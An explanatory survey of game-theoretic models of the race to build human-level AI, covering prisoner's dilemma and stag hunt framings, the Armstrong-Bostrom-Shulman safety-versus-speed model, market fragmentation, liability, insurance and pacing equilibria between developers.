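# Competition between developers, states and AI systems before and after human-level AI

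## The two periods of competition and what changes between them

Companies and states compete to build more capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems before others do. They usually aim for human-level AI, which can do nearly all the cognitive work of a skilled person at a comparable or lower cost. Many sources call this artificial general intelligence (AGI). The competition has two periods. In the first, the development race, companies and states compete to build systems that do not exist yet. If they succeed, competition can continue in a second period among very large numbers of those systems and among the people and institutions that own them. The AI population is all the copies and variants running at one time, whether they have one owner or several.

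Safety and cooperation require sacrifices in both periods, but the reasons to make those sacrifices differ. Researchers can observe the first period, the development race, as it happens, while their knowledge of the second comes mostly from theory.

### A picture of each period

Suppose three companies have each just trained a new model, and each must decide how many weeks to test it before release. Longer testing finds more faults but gives the other two companies time to win customers and investors. The safety cost, which some authors call the alignment tax or safety tax, is the speed, performance or money that a developer gives up to make a system safer. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) treats safety as a tax on capability, in that ability checks and staged releases slow a developer down and reduce the risk. In the three companies, people make the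 testing decision a few times a year, and each company knows who its rivals are.

Suppose several organisations each run millions of AI workers, which write software, negotiate contracts and do the research for their own next version. An organisation that wants more workers copies the ones it has. If it finds a fault in them, it has to withdraw or retrain millions of copies while its rivals' copies keep working. Testing is then an ongoing expense, and AI systems may do much of the testing and make some of the decisions.

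### What changes

The first change is in who competes. Roussel and colleagues model the development race with only two states because computing hardware and talent are so concentrated. An AI population has far more members, and it is less clear which of them count as separate competitors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents that serve their owners faithfully can still come into conflict when the owners' interests diverge, and that a group of agents can acquire goals or abilities that no single member has. An agreement among owners might therefore not cover everything that matters.

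AI workers can also multiply much faster than human ones. Hammond and colleagues point out that a developer can spread the cost of training a system over millions of copies. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that the AI population could grow 25-fold a year, doubling in under three months. Human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. The estimate extends two trends from early 2025. Efficiency gains were cutting the cost of running a system of given ability about tenfold a year, and the hardware available for running systems was growing about 2.5 times a year. The estimate also assumes that developers use all the gains to run more copies and none to run better ones.

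Fast copying makes small differences in growth rate add up quickly. Selection pressure is the tendency of types that grow or copy faster to become a larger share of the whole. It can cause careless types to spread even if nobody chooses to be careless. In an invented example, two equally large groups of AI workers grow 25-fold and 20-fold a year. The second grows more slowly because its owner spends more on checks. After three years the more careful owner has about a third of the workers, and after ten years about a tenth.

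It is harder to say what would count as winning in the second period. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, observe that a race needs a goal state, and that nobody speaks of a race for gross domestic product. For those who favour racing, the goal is an advantage large enough for one actor to overpower all rivals, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage. An actor that gained and used one could set up a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making power at the top that can prevent challenges to itself. The alternative is a multipolar world, in which several independent powers persist and none can overrule the rest. Competition within an AI population matters most in a multipolar world, since a singleton could regulate it.

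Human-level AI need not bring a decisive lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that such a lead may depend on the gap between rivals rather than on reaching a particular level of ability. If so, a country just behind the leader would remain safe from domination. Whether automated AI research would widen that gap is a separate dispute. Many formal models don't address the problem because they end when human-level AI arrives. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own work, noting that a state that lost the race might still build its own system, which would change both its choices and the chance of disaster.

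The last change concerns safety. In the model of Roussel and colleagues, a state that races accepts a single 15 per cent chance of catastrophe if it wins. In an AI population, the danger may instead be a hazard, which is the rate of catastrophe per unit of time, given that none has happened yet. With a constant hazard λ, the chance of getting through *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). A hazard of 1 per cent a year produces a cumulative risk of 15 per cent in about sixteen years and 63 per cent in a century. Getting through the arrival of human-level AI would then do little to ensure long-term safety, and someone would have to keep working to hold the hazard down.

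Hazards also exist before human-level AI. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models a development race in which danger persists, even if every developer pauses, until safety research can handle the most capable existing system. Developers in the first period can hope that safety research will catch up and end the danger, whereas in the second, an AI population that keeps changing may need checks indefinitely.

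### One table, two games

Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Its central idea is equilibrium, a set of choices from which no actor gains by changing its own choice alone. Roussel and colleagues illustrate it with two friends who prefer different coffee shops but would rather sit together than apart. Meeting at either shop is an equilibrium. An equilibrium is stable, but it may still be worse for everybody than some other result.

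A simple model of the development race comes from the research organisation RAND. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, have two countries choose at the same moment between a baseline pace and an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risk. Exactly one country gets AGI first. It receives *A*, and the other receives a smaller benefit *B*. Countries that choose the same pace have equal chances, while a baseline country facing an accelerated one wins with a probability *x* below one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c*, which stands for catastrophic risk. Setting *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = ¼ (numbers chosen only for illustration) gives these expected payoffs, with Country 1's first:

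| | Country 2: baseline | Country 2: accelerated |
|---|---|---|
| **Country 1: baseline** | 6, 6 | 4 − *c*, 8 − *c* |
| **Country 1: accelerated** | 8 − *c*, 4 − *c* | 6 − *c*, 6 − *c* |

Let *c* be 1. A country that accelerates gets 7 instead of 6 if its rival keeps to the baseline, and 5 instead of 3 if its rival also accelerates. The countries are therefore in a prisoner's dilemma. Each accelerates, whatever it expects the other to do, and both get 5 when they could have had 6.

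If *c* rises to 3 and nothing else changes, a country facing a baseline rival gets 5 from accelerating and 6 from holding back. Against an accelerating rival, it still does better by accelerating, getting 3 rather than 1. There are now two equilibria, one where both countries stay at baseline and one where both accelerate, and both countries prefer the first. This is a stag hunt, named after hunters who can catch a stag together or a hare alone, and who will each go for the stag if sure the other will too. Abraham and colleagues call it a coordination game, and other authors call it a trust dilemma. The switch to a stag hunt comes at *c* = 2, which equals (½ − *x*)(*A* − *B*), the extra chance of winning from acceleration multiplied by the gap between first and second place.

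The two games need different remedies. In the prisoner's dilemma, a country will accelerate even if it is certain that its rival will show restraint, so reassurance doesn't help and the payoffs have to change. A penalty can change them, and so can a commitment, which is a promise that the other side has reason to believe because breaking it is impossible or would leave the promiser worse off. In the stag hunt, the countries lack confidence in each other's restraint, so verification, the ways for one party to check that another is keeping an agreement, may be enough.

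The table also shows a hazard externality, the share of the risk created by one actor's speed that others bear. When one country departs from mutual restraint, it gains 2 − *c* and its rival loses 2 + *c*. The 2 is only a transfer of expected winnings, but *c* is a loss to each country, and the rival's loss of *c* is the externality. If the accelerating country had to bear both losses of *c*, accelerating would stop benefiting it once *c* passed 1 instead of 2.

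The table assumes, perhaps wrongly, that the cost *c* is the same whether one country accelerates or both do. A second racer therefore adds no danger, and racing is always the best reply to a racer. Other models drop this assumption. Fudenberg and Koh study pacing, which means slowing or pausing capability development so that safety work can catch up. They find that, of the two patterns, only racing can occur in equilibrium when the hazard is low, either can occur in a middle range, and only pacing can occur when the hazard is high.

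### Which game is it?

Advocates of racing usually describe a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) reply in *The Manhattan Trap* that the advocates' own premises imply a trust dilemma. Those premises are that the winner gains a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by revising a payoff table. They start with payoffs of 3 for each side if neither races, 4 for racing alone, 2 each if both race and 0 for being left behind. Severe risks lower the payoff for mutual racing to 1, which still leaves a prisoner's dilemma. Doubts about the decisive lead then lower the payoff for racing alone to 3, and the gains from cooperation raise the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, which turns the game into a stag hunt. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum ask readers to rely only on the order of the payoffs, but an advocate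 of racing would dispute that order.

The online essay *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reduces the disagreement to one probability. Winning is worth *W*, catastrophe is a loss of *D*, and *p* is the chance that whoever builds the system first loses control of it. If nobody builds, the payoff is zero. Building alone is attractive only while (1 − *p*)*W* is larger than *pD*, so the dilemma turns into a stag hunt at *p* = *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 50 per cent if catastrophe is as bad as winning is good, and 10 per cent if it is nine times as bad. A commenter on the essay objected that leaders who expect AI to save them from ageing may value winning very highly, which would raise the threshold. The algebra is sound, but *p*, *W* and *D* have to be estimated separately, and rivals who estimate them differently may believe they are playing different games.

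There may also be no dilemma. In the game used in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe companies earn more per round than two safe ones, which game theorists call Deadlock. Only the risk of disaster, which builds up over the race, can make mutual safety the better outcome. Two companies that are always safe expect 59 points each, and two that are always unsafe expect 68 points multiplied by their chance of avoiding disaster, so mutual safety is better once the chance of disaster exceeds about 13 per cent. People who think the risk is lower than that can coherently conclude that there is no dilemma to solve.

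### A disputed line

Researchers don't agree on what counts as human-level AI. Abraham and colleagues define it as AI that can substitute for human cognition on most or all tasks of economic and military relevance, and they assume a sharp break with existing systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum set a stricter standard, requiring a system to be at least as good as the most competent people in every cognitive field. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks. It also uses a second threshold, the point at which AI contributes as much research effort as all human researchers combined, which depends on how many systems are running as well as how good each one is.

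AI reaches human level at different times on different tasks. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the best models scored little better than guessing on a test of difficult science questions in early 2023 and outscored PhD-level experts by 2025, but it treats AI that can replace human researchers as a future development. It also expects AI to speed up mathematics and computer science sooner than fields that depend on slow experiments, such as drug development.

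The periods therefore overlap. Hammond and colleagues found that groups of AI agents were already trading valuable assets and recommending actions to military commanders by early 2025, before there was any agreement that human-level AI had arrived. Developers may also keep racing to build stronger systems after it arrives. The unclear boundary between the periods may itself be dangerous. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) collects papers on whether the greatest risks lie in the unclear period before AGI or in the race itself.

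Fudenberg and Koh report that by late September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called for pacing the most advanced AI systems, and the leaders of other American AI companies had voiced support. More than 1,300 computer scientists had asked the US government to back an international effort to build the tools for pacing, while critics warned that government intervention could mainly protect established firms.

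### Kinds of evidence

The conduct of companies and governments is the most direct evidence about the development race, because they are the actors in that race and the stakes are real. It is also evidence of the habits and institutions they would bring to the second period, but of little else about that period. Earlier technology races add cases with known outcomes, though none of them produced a workforce that its owner could copy.

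Formal models can address either period. They show what follows from stated assumptions, and often which assumption a disagreement depends on, such as the cost *c* above. Most models about AI end when someone wins, but some include cumulative risks. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) adds such risks to a model of the race and finds that they could create conditions for cooperation. For competition within an AI population, researchers rely more on economic and evolutionary theory about labour, growth and selection. That theory draws on long experience with people and organisms, but none with human-level AI.

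Experiments with people are mainly relevant to the first period, when people still make the decisions. They can isolate one cause, such as falling behind, but the players risk far less than a company or a state does. Researchers now put AI agents into similar games. In *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), language models play companies in a race that lasts nine rounds on average, where an unsafe step covers one and a half times the distance of a safe one. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) uses written scenarios and matches capability races to the prisoner's dilemma and the adoption of safe practices to the stag hunt. It therefore assumes which game fits each situation, which theorists dispute. Experiments with AI agents come closest to direct evidence about the second period, but they test present systems in small games. Hammond and colleagues noted in 2025 that groups of advanced agents were still rare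 in use and often confined to controlled settings such as automated warehouses.

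## Models in which each developer chooses its safety level once

In the simplest models of the development race, each developer decides once how careful to be. All developers choose at the same time, and none can watch its rivals during the race and respond. These models leave out much of what companies do, but they let researchers calculate how safety is affected by rivalry, the number of developers and what developers know about their rivals.

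### Capability minus safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models *n* teams racing to build the first true AI, and assumes that this AI will be very powerful. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. (The letter *c* no longer stands for the cost of catastrophe, as it did in the RAND table.) Each team then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, builds the AI first.

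The winner's safety level, *s*, is the probability that its AI works as intended. A disaster, equally bad for every team, occurs with probability 1 − *s*. The losing teams' safety levels do not affect this probability, because only the winner's AI runs.

A team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI succeeds, where *e* is enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues leave out teams that would prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. Enmity need not involve hatred, and between companies it is mostly the commercial cost of coming second. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) applies the same set-up to firms, which may prefer a rival's success to a disaster because coming first is only a modest advantage, or because a disaster would damage the wider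 economy they depend on.

A larger µ makes talent and resources matter more compared with skipping precautions. If µ is 5, the strongest team can be far enough ahead to win while taking every precaution. If µ is close to 0, the teams are nearly equal, so skipping precautions decides the race, and in equilibrium no team takes any precautions.

### How far ahead a team must be to be safe

If every team knows every other team's capability, only the two most capable teams matter. The capability gap between them is Δ, and the leader's safety level is *s*.

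If the runner-up lets the leader win, it expects to get (1 − *e*)*s*, where *s* is the chance that the leader's AI works and 1 − *e* is the value of a rival's success. To overtake, it must cut its own safety to just below *s* − Δ, and it then expects to get almost *s* − Δ. Overtaking is better for it whenever *s* − Δ is larger than (1 − *e*)*s*, which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*. The highest safety level at which the leader can keep its lead is therefore Δ/*e*, up to the maximum of 1. The runner-up will have cut its own safety to (1 − *e*) times the leader's level, and it gains nothing by cutting further.

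If the gap is 0.2 and enmity is 0.5, then at equilibrium the leader's safety level is 0.4, the runner-up's is 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 60 per cent. If the leader chose 0.6 instead, the runner-up would expect a payoff of 0.3 from staying behind and nearly 0.4 from overtaking, so it would overtake. The leader could regain first place by lowering its safety slightly, the runner-up could do the same, and they could continue until they reached 0.4 and 0.2. Armstrong and colleagues describe this kind of step-by-step reduction as one way real teams might reach the equilibrium.

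If the gap is the same but enmity is 1, the runner-up gains nothing from the leader's success and will abandon all safety to prevent it. The leader then can't raise its safety level above 0.2 without losing its lead, so the chance of disaster is 80 per cent. It would need to be one point ahead to choose complete safety, compared with half a point when enmity is 0.5.

### Enmity, crowding and knowledge

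Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for the case where each team knows only its own capability. Weaker teams then choose lower safety levels. A team with capability *x* chooses safety of *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), up to a maximum of 1. For two teams at full enmity (*n* = 2, *e* = 1), this is half the team's capability.

If no team knows even its own capability, they all choose µ/(*en*), again up to 1. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth *s* times *e*. The cut lowers the team's payoff only if it wins, which happens one time in *n*, so the expected loss is ε/*n*. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives the formula. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought such ignorance was close to the real state of AI research, in which organisations knew what staff and money they had but not how hard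 the problem was.

Their formulas give these chances of disaster for some illustrative values:

| Teams, enmity and capability range | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1, µ = 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |
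| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 3% | 10% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5, µ = 5 | 0% | 1% | 22% |

Enmity raises the danger because it multiplies the gain from beating a rival. With no enmity, no team would give up any safety. This result depends on little in the model besides the assumption that safety slows a team down.

Adding teams usually raises the danger too. When teams know nothing about capabilities, each wins less often in a crowded field, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while a small cut in safety still raises its chance of winning by as much as before. When teams know everything, the leader is more likely to face a close second, because the average gap between the best two, µ/(*n* + 1), shrinks as the number of teams *n* grows. This second result depends on every team drawing its capability from the same range. Adding a company far behind the two leaders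 would not change the danger when teams know everything.

The last two rows of the table show an exception. When teams know only their own capability and capabilities vary widely, a race with five teams is safer than one with two, because only weak teams take risks with safety and a weak team rarely wins against four others.

The effect of knowledge surprised Armstrong and colleagues most. The race is always at least as safe when teams know nothing as when they know something. At full enmity, it is also at least as dangerous when they know every team's position (public knowledge) as when they know only their own (private knowledge). Armstrong and colleagues treat this as a case of what Bostrom named an information hazard, true information that does harm by spreading. With private knowledge, the winner takes large risks only if all the teams happen to be weak, but with public knowledge, it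 takes them whenever another team is close behind, however strong both are. In the fourth row, however, where enmity is low and the range of capability is narrow, public knowledge is safer than private. They therefore recommend more sharing in that situation and more secrecy where capability or enmity is high, but warn that secrecy may make it harder to build the trust that an agreement needs.

### A race that the better team can lose

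In this model the team with the highest score always wins, however small its lead. A slight cut in safety can therefore decide the winner between two close rivals, so it is dangerous for them to know that they are close.

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) keeps the trade-off between capability and safety but lets luck affect who wins. In its model of two states, a state with score *k* beats a rival with score *k*′ with probability *e*^(*mk*)/(*e*^(*mk*) + *e*^(*mk*′)), where *e* is the mathematical constant 2.718, not enmity. The parameter *m* is the decisiveness of the race. At *m* = 0 both states have an equal chance of winning, and as *m* grows without limit the result approaches the Armstrong model. If the states have equal scores, one that gives up 0.1 of safety raises its chance of winning from 50 to 73 per cent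 if *m* is 10, but only to 55 per cent if *m* is 2.

A less decisive race is usually safer, because cutting corners does less to improve the chance of winning. Decisiveness also determines whether openness makes the race safer. When two states learn each other's capabilities, they compete less if they are far apart but drop their precautions to win if they are close. The added danger between close rivals outweighs the reduced danger between distant ones only when decisiveness is high. In an example with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge once decisiveness, *m*, rises above 6, the level at which a lead of 0.2 brings victory about 77 per cent of the time. Even then the extra danger may be slight. In an infinitely decisive race with the same values, the chance of disaster under the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues is about 49 per cent whether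 knowledge is public or private. The finding that ignorance is safest is more robust, since Emery-Xu and colleagues prove that a race in which no state knows even its own capability is never more dangerous than one with private knowledge.

Nobody can measure *m* for the development race. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect it to be high when a new technology is a new version of an existing one, and low when researchers still have to search widely for an idea that works. On that reasoning, developers who expect to reach human-level AI by scaling up their current systems are in a more decisive race than developers who think it needs a new discovery. Developers' beliefs may matter as much as the truth, because those who wrongly think progress is fast and certain will give up safety for an advantage that doesn't exist.

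Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that only the winner can cause a disaster. They let overall safety be a weighted average of the winner's and the loser's, which might apply if both test dangerous systems during the race. This makes the race more dangerous, because each state gets only part of the benefit of its own precautions and some of the risk comes from the loser, which is likely to be the weaker and less careful of the two. In an infinitely decisive race in which neither state knows anything, again with µ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, both states choose a safety level of 0.8 if only the winner's safety counts. If the loser's counts equally, they choose 0.44, and the chance of disaster rises from 20 to 56 per cent. The shared version seems more realistic, since several AI developers are releasing powerful systems at about the same time.

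All these results on openness assume that each developer chooses its safety level once. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a finding by Fudenberg and Koh that hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain when developers can respond to what they see.

### Dividing a fixed pool of resources

Armstrong and colleagues treat capability as a matter of luck and give the teams no budget. In practice, a company decides how to divide its researchers and computing power between safety work and its next model. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model this choice in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*. In their model, firms divide scarce resources between speed, which raises a firm's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of "doom" but delays arrival.

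In their model, fragmentation divides an industry into more firms without changing its total resources, such as chips and researchers. Each firm then devotes a larger share of its resources to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to be catastrophic. Through a different argument, this supports the result of Armstrong and colleagues on the number of teams, and it contradicts the usual presumption that more competitors serve the public better.

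Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that above a critical number of firms, firms race even though achieving AGI has negative expected value for the firm that does it. When there are fewer firms, each expects to gain from achieving AGI. Dziuda explains in the university's account of the work (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a firm that stays out still suffers the catastrophe if a rival causes it, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

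An invented example shows how this can be rational. Let success be worth 10 to the winner and catastrophe be worth −30 to every firm, and let the chance of catastrophe be 40 per cent whoever builds the system. Winning is then worth 6 − 12 = −6, while losing, or staying out while another firm wins, is worth −12. Each firm prefers to win, though all would be better off if nobody built AGI, which would be worth 0. A firm would hold back if it were sure that every rival would too, which makes this game a stag hunt. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a continuous-time model, in which firms under enough competitive pressure invest and deploy as fast as they can despite an expected loss. Fear of a shared catastrophe does not restrain these firms, though it is supposed to restrain nuclear powers.

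Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the same critical market size. Below that size, more resources can make arrival safer, because developers put some of the addition into safety. Above it, more resources make arrival more dangerous. A limit on computing power would therefore delay AGI in either case, but it could make arrival safer in a crowded industry and more dangerous in a concentrated one. Dziuda suggests combining policies that limit the number of competitors with support for those that remain. This advice is hard to apply without knowing whether the present industry is above the critical size. That size must depend on how much firms value being first and how much risk a given amount of safety spending removes, and estimates of both vary enormously.

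Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that commitments can also help. If one firm can convince the others that it will move slowly and carefully, they should slow down too, and all of them can end up better off. The two-team Armstrong model can give the same result. With a gap of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the leader's safety level and expected payoff are both 0.2. If the leader commits to complete safety before the race, the runner-up can win with a safety level just under 0.9 and has no reason to go lower. The chance of disaster falls from 80 per cent to just over 10 per cent, and the leader's expected payoff rises to 0.45, even though it loses the race. At full enmity, its expected payoff from committing would be zero, so it would never commit. Rivals also have to believe the commitment, and a company that could secretly drop its precautions in the last month of the race would struggle to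 convince them.

The same logic helps explain why heads of AI companies ask for regulation while they race. According to Bueno de Mesquita, firms may support regulation out of self-interest, because rules that bind everyone reduce the pressure on each firm to sacrifice safety.

### Safety as product quality

Economists might object that these models start from a false premise, since competition often rewards safety. If an AI system deletes a customer's files or cites made-up court cases in a legal brief, its maker loses sales to a more careful rival. Injured people can sue, and insurers charge careless firms more. Much of what developers call safety work also makes a system more useful, because customers want a system that does what they ask.

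To put the objection into the Armstrong model, suppose that customers reward safety with enough extra revenue to restore half of the speed lost to it. Each point of safety then lowers a team's score by only half a point. To make up a gap of 0.2, the runner-up has to give up 0.4 of safety instead of 0.2. At full enmity, the leader can therefore choose a safety level of 0.4 without being overtaken, up from 0.2. If customers restored all of the speed, no team would gain by reducing safety and there would be no race to the bottom. But customer demand helps prevent catastrophes only if customers reward the precautions that prevent them.

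Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, separates product accidents, which harm a firm's own customers, from accidents that harm other people. He finds that market forces reinforce legal liability for product accidents and small risks, but discipline firms too little when an accident is catastrophic and the victims are not customers. Competition can also discourage safety research, because the research has large upfront costs and rivals can copy the results, so a firm that pays for it gets only part of the benefit. A serious accident at one company would hurt the whole industry's reputation, so each firm has less incentive to prevent one than the industry as a whole does.

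Liability deters a company less once the possible damage exceeds the company's assets. A company with assets of $100 billion that runs a 1 per cent risk of an accident costing $1 billion can expect to pay for all of the expected harm, which is $10 million. If the accident would instead cost $10 trillion, the expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose no more than it owns, so its expected payment is $1 billion, or one hundredth of the expected harm. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof. If the catastrophe also destroyed the courts and the claimants, the firm would pay nothing.

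Punishing teams after a disaster would not change their behaviour in the Armstrong model. A disaster already reduces the winning team's payoff to zero, the lowest possible value, and the teams still accept large risks of one. A penalty has to reach them before the disaster to change what they do.

Insurers charge developers in advance, and they can also inspect developers, refuse to cover reckless ones and pay for safety research. Trout thinks this could work particularly well for catastrophic accidents, provided it outweighs the tendency of insured firms to take less care. Because insurance policies typically exclude such risks, he thinks governments would have to require cover, preferably from a specialised insurer that the few large AI developers own jointly. Trout works for a company that underwrites AI risks, although it did not fund his research. His proposal could extend market discipline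 to disasters too expensive for any single developer to pay for. But an insurer has no more reason than a developer to take into account a loss that it would not survive to pay.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* is more optimistic about liability. Developers can't tell before release how bad a failure would be, and small and existential disasters may both come from the same fault, a system whose aims differ from those its makers intended. Fear of lawsuits after a survivable accident could therefore keep a developer from releasing an unsafe system. The strength of this effect depends on how much the precautions against small disasters overlap with those against existential ones. A test that catches a system disobeying instructions in ordinary use protects the developer's revenue as well as other people's lives. But a developer racing a close rival still has a strong incentive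 to skip tests for a system that behaves well until nobody can stop it, because those tests don't attract customers and nobody would survive the failure to sue.

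## Models in which developers can speed up, slow down or pause

A company that sees a rival skip tests or pause can decide whether to do the same. Researchers can use models that allow such responses to study whether restraint would last without a regulator. In several of these models, safety research can also catch up while developers wait, so a pause has some value beyond delay.

### Short races and long ones

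*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race for AI supremacy as a series of rounds in which each developer plays safe or unsafe. Safe play costs money and moves the developer forward one step, while unsafe play costs nothing and moves it forward *s* steps, where *s* is more than 1. Every round brings in some revenue, and the developer that finishes first takes a much larger prize. A developer that always plays unsafe has probability *p* of a setback that wipes out everything it has earned, and one that plays unsafe half the time runs half that risk. An unsafe developer may also be found out in any round, in which case it earns nothing for that round.

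Han and colleagues model a population of 100 developers that race in pairs. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safe and then copy their rival's last move. The model assumes that developers tend to imitate whoever earns more, rather than work out the best strategy. Han and colleagues then calculate which strategies become common.

In a short race the prize matters far more than the revenue along the way. Two unsafe developers reach the prize *s* times as fast as two safe ones but lose it with probability *p*, so both do better by playing safe when *p* is above 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer paired with a safe one takes the whole prize, so safe play spreads only when *p* is above 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe play is one and a half times as fast, these limits are 33 and 78 per cent. When *p* is below 33 per cent, developers play unsafe and earn more that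 way. When it is above 78 per cent, they play safe without being forced to. Between the two limits they would all earn more by playing safe, but imitation leads them to play unsafe, and regulation raises their earnings only in this range.

With more than two developers in each race, the range where regulation helps grows and the range where safety spreads unaided disappears, because a larger group is more likely to contain at least one developer that is always unsafe, and that developer wins.

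In a long race the prize is so distant that revenue from each round matters more. Safe developers and copiers become the norm, and developers can then be too cautious. In Han and colleagues' example, two developers share revenue of 4 per round, and safe play costs each of them 1. Two safe developers therefore earn 1 each per round. Two unsafe developers whom nobody inspects earn 2 each, multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, so they do better whenever the risk of a setback is below 50 per cent. Over part of that range, copiers still drive out unsafe developers, and more inspection makes the population safer but lowers its earnings. Han and colleagues conclude that a regulator should encourage risk-taking in that case.

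They measure welfare as the developers' average payoff, which restricts how far that advice applies. A 30 per cent chance of disaster can count as acceptable because the developers gain from taking it. Han and colleagues get the same limits for short races when a setback hits every developer in the race, but the measure still leaves out people outside the race. A regulator would also have to know whether the race was short or long, which developers themselves disagree about.

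### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Unlike that model, Fudenberg and Koh's lets firms pause and makes the danger depend on the state of safety research. At every moment, each of two firms chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). A firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a year of racing adds one unit. The frontier is the leading firm's capability.

A safety threshold represents progress in safety research and institutions. It rises at a constant speed *g*, between 0 and 1, which the firms can't influence. If *g* is 0.5, safety work needs two years to catch up with one year of racing. There is no danger while the frontier is at or below the threshold. Above it, both firms face the same hazard, which may grow with the frontier's distance from the threshold. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

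Until a disaster happens, each firm's profit rises at rate *a* with its own capability and falls at rate *b* with its rival's. Since *a* is larger than *b*, both firms gain when they advance together. Development costs nothing in the model, and a firm slows down only to protect its own future profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms would slow down more readily if they also counted some of the losses a disaster would cause others.

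Suppose the firms are level and at the threshold. If both race, their profits grow at *a* − *b* per year, but they face the hazard. If both pace, they advance at speed *g*, stay on the threshold and face no danger, and their profits grow at *g*(*a* − *b*). Pacing lowers growth by (1 − *g*)(*a* − *b*) but avoids the hazard, so it is worth at least as much as racing when the effective hazard is at least that large. The effective hazard is the constant hazard under which racing would be worth as much as it is under the real hazard, which may rise as the race goes on.

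With *g* = 0.5, *a* = 0.3 and *b* = 0.2, the two are equal at 0.05, or about 5 per cent a year. If the firms also discount future profits at 15 per cent a year, joint pacing is worth 10 times current annual profit. Joint racing is worth about 14 times at a hazard of 2 per cent a year, 10 times at 5 per cent and under 7 times at 10 per cent. At a hazard of 2 per cent, both firms prefer to race, even though racing gives them a one-in-three chance of disaster within twenty years.

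### What each firm will do alone

That comparison shows which outcome the firms would choose together. Whether either outcome is an equilibrium depends on what one firm can gain by changing its own speed. With the same numbers, the results are:

| Effective hazard | Better for both firms | Possible in equilibrium |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Joint racing | Racing |
| 0.05 to 0.15 | Joint pacing | Racing or pacing |
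| Above 0.15 | Joint pacing | Pacing |

Below 0.05, no pacing arrangement can last. A firm that races from the threshold gets at least the joint-racing payoff whatever its rival does, so it will not accept an arrangement that gives it less. The lower limit for pacing is therefore the same number that comes from the payoff comparison.

The upper limit of racing, (1 − *g*)*a*, comes from the decision of a firm that is on the threshold and ahead of a rival that never slows down. The rival's progress hurts the firm whether it races or not, so *b* doesn't affect the decision. By pacing, the firm gives up (1 − *g*)*a* in profit growth but avoids the hazard for as long as it remains ahead. If the hazard is above 0.15, the firm does better by slowing down for a while, even though the rival will never do the same, so a plan to race in all circumstances can't be an equilibrium.

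In the middle range, each firm's best speed depends on what it expects the other to do. A leader that slows down does well if its rival catches up and then paces alongside it, but if the rival keeps racing, the leader loses its lead and gains nothing. This is a stag hunt with a continuous choice of speed. The firms can sustain pacing in this range if each threatens to race forever once either one stops pacing.

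Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain. If the hazard above the threshold is constant, raising *g* from 0.5 to 0.8 lowers the limits from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06. More patient firms also pace more readily if the hazard grows during the race, because they give more weight to the dangerous years at the end. But if the hazard grows in proportion to the distance, racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety research advances almost as fast as the firms can.

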